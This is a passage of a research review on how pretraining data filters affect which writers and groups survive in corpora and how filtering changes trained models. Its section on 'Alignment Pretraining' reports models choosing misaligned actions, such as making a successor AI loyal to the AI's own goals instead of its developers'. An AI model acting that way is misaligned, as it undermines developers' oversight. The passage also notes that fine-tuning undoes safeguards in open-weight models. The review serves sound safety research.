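In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers. They collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, and used that page to identify each site's main topic, its country, its owner's occupation, and whether the owner was a person or an organisation. They then ran ten filters on one other randomly chosen page from each site: five quality models, the Gopher rules and four language identification models.

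Apart from the rules, which have fixed thresholds, the filters produce scores that developers have cut at different points. The team therefore looked at both ends of the range, asking whose pages fell in the lowest-scoring 10% and whose in the highest-scoring 10%. A group that a filter treated like the average would have 10% of its pages in each. (Tied scores forced different cut-offs for two of the language models.)

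The quality classifiers mostly sorted pages by subject. A classifier with a reference set like GPT-3's put 38% of the pages from news correspondents' sites in the top tenth and 33% of those from home inspectors' sites in the bottom tenth. A classifier trained on Wikipedia alone gave high scores to prize laureates and sopranos, and low scores to wedding planners, dental assistants and people who described themselves as "momma" or "mama". The pages of people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak.

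The Gopher rules also removed pages unevenly. They removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law, and 42% of pages by jewellery designers but 16% by counsellors. When the researchers read pages from the topics that filters removed most, they found many product names and specifications. The main content of these pages may have been pictures.

Lucy and colleagues found that organisations did worse than individuals under every filter, although the team had expected them to do better because they can afford editors. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Filters therefore do not always favour the powerful, and the team also found no significant relationship between a country's GDP and its scores.

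Geography mattered most for language identification. One widely used model, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of this gap reflects subject matter, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring topic about equipment and product quality. But Asian sites still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four language identification models after the researchers controlled for topic and page length. The researchers read the paragraphs that the models had not recognised as English and found two reasons for this. Some paragraphs were in English but full of unfamiliar names of people, places and products. Others were in another language, on pages that mixed languages or offered a translation. A filter that assigns one language to each page can remove the English text on these pages too.

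These figures probably understate the effect of language identification, because the team started with pages that a language identification model had already rated as more likely than not to be English. They also tested each filter separately, whereas real pipelines apply several in a row. Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would rather keep their work out of training data, so exclusion isn't always a loss to the writer.

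### African American Language in 12 corpora

The "about" pages seldom state a person's race or dialect, so they can't show how filters affect African American Language (AAL). Deas and colleagues ran their dialect classifier on 12 open corpora, sampling the four largest. In each corpus, it labelled less than 0.2% of documents as AAL.

| Corpus | Documents labelled as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
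| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2, at the top, has had relatively little filtering, though its figure is uncertain by 0.09 points either way. Most of these corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, so the ranking alone can't show what the filters did. FineWeb-Edu is an exception, because its developers made it by filtering FineWeb with a single classifier. Its share of AAL is about one-thirtieth of FineWeb's, so documents labelled as AAL were about 30 times less likely than the average document to pass the educational filter.

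This helps explain why the FineWeb-Edu model was worse than the FineWeb model at predicting AAL tweets. Determining whether the filter rejects AAL in particular or all informal writing would require an equivalent figure for informal writing in other varieties of English.

Deas and colleagues also compared 16 language, toxicity and quality filters. They took 235,490 texts from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, and an equal number that it rated at least 80% likely to be White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL texts lower average scores, so those filters are more likely to remove AAL texts. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference set, which is odd because Wikipedia contains so little AAL. The paper doesn't explain this result.

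The comparison has two weaknesses. The AAL texts were on average a third shorter, and Gururangan and colleagues had found that length alone can change a quality score a lot. More seriously, many of the texts may not have been AAL at all. When the three native speakers read texts from C4, they found features of AAL in only 45% of those that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAL. They found them in just 23% of those rated above 90%, so the classifier was least accurate at its highest ratings. Its developers had built it for tweets, and on web pages it often reacted to lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

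The filter comparison used only texts rated above 80%, the range in which readers confirmed the label least often in C4. The low scores could therefore partly reflect filters correctly marking down keyword spam. The percentages in the table also include mislabelled texts, so the true share of AAL is probably well below the labelled share, unless the classifier also misses a lot of AAL. The readers' check could not measure how much it misses.

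A second experiment avoided the classifier's errors on web pages by using AAL tweets, hip hop lyrics and interview transcripts from a collection of regional AAL. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the other two kinds of text, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. But transcripts of everyday speech are scarce online, so even a filter that favours them will keep few. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare the two effects, and the C4 blocklist shows that a filter alone can make a large difference.

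Much of the AAL that survives filtering is a poor record of how people speak. Of the C4 texts with AAL features, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to have a human author, and others came from companies imitating AAL on social media. About 12% of the C4 texts that the classifier labelled as AAL shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics.

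### Who is written about

Filters also affect which people a corpus mentions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They found people's names on these pages and matched them to entries in Wikidata, an open database that records gender and place of birth. They then ran seven filters and counted how many mentions each one removed. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

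| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Wikipedia reference set (quality) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
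| OpenWebText reference set (quality) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Most of the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, although the difference for Perspective was negligible. The two quality classifiers removed mentions of men at higher rates, and they removed far more text than the other filters.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harm systematically increases the underrepresentation of women. That holds for the toxicity filters, but they change the make-up of the corpus only slightly. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering. The C4 word list reduced this to 21.2%, while the quality classifier with OpenWebText as its reference set raised it to 24.7%. A pipeline that used both could easily end up with a larger share of women than it started with. The imbalance in the original sample is much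 larger than any change the filters made, although Wikidata's own shortage of entries on women accounts for some of it.

The removal rates for the word lists are also lower than they would be in practice, because the experiment removed single sentences while C4's developers dropped whole pages.

The occupations of the people mentioned suggest why filters remove mentions of women more often. Among Western women, the most common occupation in the removed sentences was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. Men's occupations hardly changed. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing this material isn't necessarily bad, and bias against writing about women doesn't explain the whole gap. But a filter aimed at sexual content still changes how often women appear.

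Word lists also match text their compilers never meant to catch. The most frequent match from the C4 list was "dick", which is presumably often a first name in sentences about named people. One of the five most frequent matches from Hatebase, a list of slurs, was "married to".

### Transgender people and Central Americans

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to transgender people and to regions of the world. They tested four filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs after deployment. The filters were the C4 and Hatebase word lists, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The table gives the share of sentences each system flagged.

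| Sentences mentioning | C4 list | Hatebase | Dolma | HateBERT | Three guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 38.1–68.3% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 0.1% | 21.5–43.6% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 0.2% | 30.1–56.5% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 0.1% | 19.4–42.1% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 0.4% | 65.9–98.7% |

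The paper reports that both filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. Among the filters, though, only the C4 word list clearly does this for transgender people and Central Americans. Hatebase flagged both groups less often than their comparison groups.

A larger problem is that the researchers calculated these rates from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the rates don't show how often a filter flags sentences about a group in general. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences that mention one group, 8 of them because of the C4 list. They also flag 40 of 1,000 sentences that mention a second group, 20 of them because of the list. The list's rate is 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, even though it flagged fewer sentences about the first group.

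The figures show that when a filter flags a sentence about transgender people, the C4 list's mostly sexual vocabulary is more often the reason. The guardrails may be flagging the same content, since they agreed with the C4 list more than with any other filter. The figure for Central Americans is so close to 100% that a few repetitive pages could be responsible. The confidence intervals wouldn't reflect this because they treat every sentence as independent.

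Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. They would have kept one sentence, flagged by Dolma's classifier, that explained how to examine a wart, and another that described a character apparently modelled on the transgender activist Sylvia Rivera. These examples fit an earlier finding by Dodge and colleagues that blocklists suppress harmless writing by queer people and sex educators.

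However, the 88.5% is not an error rate for the filters, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed. The two students, who agreed with each other in 85% of cases, also can't represent the range of views about what is harmful.

### Which regions remain

Audits of a filter start from unfiltered text, but for the largest open corpora, researchers have more often counted the documents left after filtering. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, using only the web address, which can contain clues such as a country-code ending or a language setting.

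This worked for 26% of documents. The largest group is English text from the United Kingdom, with 1.33 billion documents, presumably because British sites often end in ".uk" while American ones tend to use ".com". At the other extreme, the corpus has 546 documents in Chichewa from Malawi. Even these counts can make coverage look broader than it is, because in a third of the combinations of language and region the team studied in detail, more than half the documents came from a single web domain.

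The labels are rough. Even the method's most confident labels matched the region declared in the page's own code only 41% of the time. Audits can also easily show gaps that don't exist. In an earlier version of the analysis, which sampled about a fiftieth of FineWeb's English text, the Caribbean seemed to have too little material on every cultural topic the team studied. That gap disappeared when the team used the full corpus.

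The regional counts can't separate the effect of filters from the uneven distribution of the web. Malawi may have few documents because people there publish little in Chichewa, because Common Crawl missed their pages, or because a filter rejected them. Al Ghussin and colleagues' method needs only an address, so it could also label the pages that FineWeb's developers discarded. Comparing the kept and discarded pages would give retention rates by region.

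### From missing text to a model's behaviour

None of these audits involved training a model, so they don't show how the removals affect one. A connection between the removals and dialect prejudice in models seems plausible. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of tweets, one in AAL and one in standard American English, and asked about their writers. The models associated the AAL tweets with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and greater criminality.

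Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, criticise the tweets used in that experiment. Crowdworkers wrote the standard English versions and were told to correct punctuation, expand acronyms and remove emoticons. Many also removed swear words, against instructions, and in more than 10% of pairs the AAL tweet contained more swearing. Some of the measured prejudice could therefore be a reaction to informality or profanity. This makes the estimate of its size less reliable, but other studies have also found bias against some dialects. Fleisig and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers of several varieties of English to assess replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found more stereotyping and condescension in replies to the less privileged varieties. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with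 newly generated questions, and it gave worse answers to those in such dialects, especially when they contained typos.

Harvey and colleagues suggest that filtering may contribute, because a model trained on little text in a dialect may understand it less well. That could account for some of Rufus's worse answers. It is a less obvious explanation for the associations with crime and low-status work, which a model presumably learns from text it has seen. The C4 blocklist can't be the whole cause. Hofmann and colleagues tested T5, which was trained on C4, but also RoBERTa, whose training text included OpenWebText.

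All these studies tested finished models, so none tested the link to filtering. It is also unclear how the removed text would change a model. Restoring everything the C4 blocklist removed would bring back a good deal of everyday AAL, along with material that native speakers considered demeaning, and the two could have opposite effects on what the model associates with AAL speakers.

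## What does removing toxic or dangerous text do to the trained model?

In experiments, removing toxic text from the training data makes a model less abusive but also a little less capable. Researchers have also removed specialist knowledge that could help someone cause harm, which can leave a model knowing almost nothing about that subject, with little damage to its other abilities.

### Less toxic output, at a price

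Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two corpora. One was C4 without its obscenity blocklist, and the other was the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including books, research papers and code. To filter for toxicity, they scored each document with Perspective, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, and removed those above a threshold. They also tried the original C4 blocklist and an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic 8% of documents.

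They measured toxic output by having the models continue openings, some toxic and others about gender, race or religion, and scoring the continuations with Perspective. They also fine-tuned the models (trained them further on examples of a task) to detect offensive text and to answer questions. The table shows the average change relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
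|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Any word on the C4 blocklist | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not given |

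The filters reduced toxic output, but even the strictest left about half of it. The blocklist had roughly the same effect as a threshold of 0.7 but removed 50% more text.

Filtering made the model slightly worse at detecting toxic text on average, and most of the decline was on the hardest tests. With the strictest filter, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on a set of deliberately difficult hate speech, but only from 91.2 to 89.4 on a more ordinary set of offensive posts. Some of the smaller changes could be noise, since the paper gives two sets of results for the model trained on all of C4, and they differ by up to 2 points on individual detection tests. But detection got steadily worse as the filter got stricter, on both C4 and the Pile, so the overall trend is probably real.

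A toxicity filter can also make a model worse at answering unrelated questions, for less obvious reasons. Longpre and colleagues point out that the filtered models had less data, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A quality classifier that removed 27% of C4 raised question-answering scores by 1.2%, while the toxicity filter that removed 24% lowered them by 2.0%. The kind of text removed probably matters too. Documents with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as the average C4 document and scored higher for quality than documents with low toxicity. In the Pile, books had the most profane and sexual content but also some of the highest quality scores, so a toxicity filter discards a good deal of fiction along with abusive text.

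Longpre and colleagues also found that quality filters increased toxic output, by 7% to 11%. They could not explain the increase, especially since removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output. Much of the effect may be noise, because it comes largely from one set of prompts on which toxic replies are rare and the measurement is imprecise. The paper also reports two sets of results for the unfiltered model, and using the other set as the baseline would reduce the increase for the strictest quality filter from 9.6% to about 4%.

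### Adding toxic text on purpose

These toxicity scores are for models straight after pretraining. Most people now use models that have also gone through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic text in pretraining might make post-training easier.

They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, roughly 20 billion tokens, and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan until these made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the mix. They trained each version twice. As expected, the added posts made the untreated models more toxic, at least up to 20%. The researchers then tried several ways of reducing toxicity:

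- **Prompting** puts an instruction to be respectful before the text.
- **Steering** shifts the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, in a direction associated with non-toxic text while it writes.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate good answers.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) are sets of prompts. Their scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic output. Loss is measured on ordinary web text and shows how much each method damages the model.

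| Method | ToxiGen: C4 | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RTP: C4 | RTP: 10% 4chan | Loss: C4 | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
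| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model with 4chan in its training data started out more toxic than the C4 model but ended up less toxic under every detoxification method. The advantage was large for DPO and small for supervised fine-tuning. The table's comparison at strong steering overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because the same strength of steering damaged that model more. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model result in similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3).

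### Why exposure might help

The explanation Li, Chen and colleagues propose starts from how networks seem to represent features of text. A feature such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's activations. There are more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. They measure the entanglement of feature *i* by its largest overlap with any other feature:

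E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i and v_j are the directions of two features, each of length 1. Steering by an amount *a* along v_i also moves the activations by a × (v_i · v_j) along v_j. If the overlap v_i · v_j is 0.8, the activations move four-fifths as far along v_j as they do along v_i. A model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity along almost the same direction as something useful, so suppressing toxicity would also damage the useful feature.

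They first tested this in a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement cannot fall below √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 here. Features in the trained network typically had an entanglement of around 0.8. A feature that was rare in the training data had a higher entanglement, which fell sharply towards the others' level as the researchers added examples of it.

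In the language models, the researchers trained a probe (a simple classifier) on the activations of each attention head, a small component of the network, to tell toxic text from harmless text. With 25% 4chan in the training mix, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more of them were very accurate. This supports the idea that toxicity had become easier to separate. But steering worked best on the models with 10% 4chan and got worse beyond that, so separability can't be the only thing that matters.

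The experiment is too narrow to support a general rule, because it used one small model design and one extreme source of toxic text. 4chan posts are also informal conversation, and no version of the mix contained an equal amount of harmless forum chat, so some of the benefit could come from the posts' style rather than their toxicity. The researchers say that developers should find the best proportion of toxic text by experiment. The benefit also depends on the later steering, which anyone who downloads the model's parameters can leave out, returning the model to its more toxic starting point.

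### Toxic sentences and stereotypes

A model can avoid insults and still favour stereotypes. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested whether toxic text contributes to such bias. BabyLMs are small models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard or read. Training one takes about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an influential early language model. The study measured bias by how often a model preferred a stereotypical sentence to its anti-stereotypical counterpart. An unbiased model would do so half the time.

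A classifier marked 3.39% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful. Dropping them reduced measured bias significantly and made the model slightly worse at grammar and general knowledge. Models that know less tend to show less bias on these tests, so Trhlik and colleagues trained another model after dropping the same number of harmless sentences. Its performance fell by about as much, but its bias did not, so removing toxic text, rather than shrinking the corpus, probably caused the reduction in bias.

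They also had a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences in inoffensive words, which reduced bias surprisingly little. They suspect that the rewriting introduced the larger model's own biases. The rewritten sentences may also have kept the old associations between groups and traits, since the larger model had instructions to preserve the original meaning.

The comparison with harmless sentences is a control that Longpre and colleagues' toxicity experiments lacked. But the models were tiny, and the tests measure sentence preferences, not behaviour in use. The researchers also apparently didn't repeat this experiment with several random seeds, as they did for a different one. They recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods, which other researchers would then need to check on larger models.

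### A filter that changed the gender balance

Filtering can also change how often a model depicts different groups. *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data for DALL·E 2, a system that generates images from written descriptions. A model trained on the remaining images produced more pictures of men and fewer of women than a model trained on the unfiltered data.

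The captions showed the same shift. The word "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent, a drop of about 9% for "woman" relative to "man". OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased. The first explanation fits the audits of text filters, in which much of the removed writing about women was pornographic.

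OpenAI left the removed images out and trained another classifier to tell the filtered data from the unfiltered data. It used the classifier's output to estimate how much rarer each kind of image had become, then gave the remaining images a correspondingly larger weight in training. If filtering cut one kind of image to 86% of its original frequency, each remaining example counts 1/0.86, or about 1.16 times, as much. With these weights, both words returned to almost their original frequencies.

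Developers could in principle weight text in the same way, but only if the filter leaves some documents of the kind they want to give more weight.

### Removing knowledge of a subject

Developers remove text about dangerous subjects because post-training can teach a model to refuse a question about pathogens, but the knowledge remains in the model. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of additional training are usually enough to undo existing safeguards. They tested whether a model that had never learned the material would be harder to misuse.

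Deep Ignorance trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. It used a language model to compile a blocklist of technical terms from biology papers. The stronger filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them, so the blocklist alone removed a lot of harmless science. The two-step process used less than 1% of the training computation.

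The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They showed no clear loss on tests of common sense, reading or subjects outside biology.

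The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what the best post-training methods withstood. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid it, but didn't change the filtered models' scores.

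The filtered models could still use information supplied to them. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods complement each other, but neither one, nor both together, withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. The researchers note that a user who can find the right passage gains little from having a model read it. They also tried adding false documents about the same subjects, hoping to replace correct knowledge with errors. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' test scores.

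### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page. If it keeps a news article with two sentences about a disease, the model can learn from those sentences, but if it discards the article, the model loses everything else in it. Even short passages can matter. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on English documents with occasional snippets of French, and found that it had picked up some basic French.

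Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the subject closest to it. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu, using the words on both sides of each token because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or to computer security. The researchers tested two methods. With *masking*, the model could still read the medical tokens but did not train on predicting them. With *removal*, the model did not train on predicting them either, and a placeholder replaced them in the text. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on data from which they had filtered whole documents.

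One study of filtering medical text estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical papers. The slowdown is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by that estimate. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is probably less precise than it looks. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, and the computation for models trained this way grows roughly with the square of their size, so the largest run used only about 870 times as much as the smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore seems to require extending the trend to models smaller than any in the study. The effect was still almost certainly very large, since models trained with either kind of filter scored around chance on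 two medical exams. In written answers to health questions, models trained with token filtering scored 10 to 20 times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

Filtering out medical tokens slightly reduced scores on biology questions but had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. In a series of smaller models, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%. For any given reduction in medical knowledge, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did. Stricter filters made the models worse at everything, as expected when up to half the text is removed.

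Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger ones. But the trend may not continue, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, as Rathi and Radford warn. Mohri and colleagues found that large models learn something even from shuffled text, which gives this concern some support. Rathi and Radford also found that randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels made the filter much less effective, even when the increase in errors was small.

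### Can a model refuse questions about a subject it never learned?

Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. Models trained without medical text might likewise be worse at recognising medical questions, and so at refusing them. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

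Models trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. Models trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering worked badly because the resulting models refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Their explanation for the contrast with toxicity is that refusing questions about a subject missing from the training data only requires telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic writing mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text, so recognising it takes experience of how people use them. In a further test that supports this, the filtered models separated medical tokens from other tokens nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted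 a model to help with vaccines but refuse questions about weapons would need it to make that kind of distinction, and a model trained without the whole field may be unable to.

### Text about AI systems

Pretraining corpora also contain many descriptions of AI, from research on deceptive models to science fiction about machines that turn on people. Some researchers worry that a model may learn from these how an AI is supposed to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

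The first model was trained on unfiltered data. For the second, a blocklist removed 9.3% of the documents in the main training stage, targeting text about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on unfiltered data plus millions of synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

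The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two groups of questions, 4,174 in total, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The first group came from articles, and the researchers had written synthetic documents about similar situations. They wrote none for the second group, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

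| Training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would give 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a weak preference for the aligned action. The documents about badly behaved AI brought it to about chance on the article questions, without giving it a clear preference for misbehaviour, and had no effect on the textbook questions. The documents about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect that carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than answers to particular scenarios. But the same model wrote both groups of questions in the same format. Choices between two written options may also be a poor guide to how a model acts during a long task.

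The improvement from filtering is hard to attribute to removing hostile portrayals of AI in particular, because the blocklist also removed general discussion of AI.

Most of the difference between the models remained after post-training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on the same 2.15 million example conversations, then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on positive documents chose it 9% of the time. This 25-point gap was down from 36 points before post-training, but the comparison is rough because the earlier test didn't include the instruction. The model trained on negative documents ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the same effect that Li, Chen and colleagues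 found with 4chan, in which early exposure to a behaviour makes it easier to correct later.

Adding the positive documents worked about as well alone as it did combined with filtering out text about AI. This is probably because filtering removes bad examples without providing good ones, while the documents, about 2,800 for each article question, described what a well-behaved AI would do and why. The documents had also reduced misaligned answers to 9%, which left little for a filter to improve. Adding documents is easier for a developer because it doesn't require finding and discarding a tenth of the corpus. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of training, and average scores on seven standard benchmarks fell by at most 4 points.

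A filter can also remove only what it recognises, so text that passes a safety screen may still make a model's behaviour worse.

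## How does deduplication change what a model memorizes?

Unlike quality and toxicity filters, which remove a text because of what it contains, deduplication removes a text because the corpus already holds another copy. Developers deduplicate to avoid wasting computation and to limit memorization, a model's ability to reproduce or recognise specific training text beyond what general knowledge of language would allow. Memorizing a software licence is harmless, but a model may also memorize a private phone number or a chapter of a copyrighted novel.

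Models are generally more likely to recite a text the more copies of it they train on, so deduplication reduces recitation but doesn't eliminate it. The methods that can handle a web-sized corpus miss some copies, and memorization also depends on model size, the amount of other text, and when the copies appear in training.

### Finding exact copies

A corpus of a billion documents contains about 5 × 10^17 pairs, far too many to compare one by one. A program can instead use a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always get the same number and different texts almost never share one, so the program can go through the corpus once and drop every text whose number it has already recorded. It can hash whole documents or parts of them. C4's developers hashed paragraphs, and RealNews's developers hashed the first 100 characters of each news article.

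Changing a single character changes the hash, so this method misses copies with small differences. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news story that opens with a place name in one version and "(AP)" in another but is otherwise identical. Hashing whole documents also misses a passage shared by two different pages.

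Lee and colleagues found such passages with a suffix array, a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by what follows. In their example, the sorted endings of "banana" are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Sorting puts repeated strings next to each other. "Ana" occurs twice in "banana", so the two endings that begin with it are neighbours. For a corpus, the program joins all the documents into one long sequence, sorts its endings and compares each with the next. If two neighbours begin with the same 50 tokens, the program removes one copy of the repeated passage. The running time grows only in proportion to the length of the corpus.

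This method can also damage documents by cutting pieces out of them. Lee and colleagues point out that source credits often repeat across pages, so the program could delete a credit and leave the text it belongs to.

### Finding near copies

Much of the repetition on the web comes from templates. C4 contains advertisements for flights from Halifax to Basel and from Maui to Dubrovnik that differ only in places, dates and numbers. To catch these, a program needs a measure of how similar two documents are. The usual choice is Jaccard similarity, the number of short word sequences that two documents share, divided by the number that appear in either:

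s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

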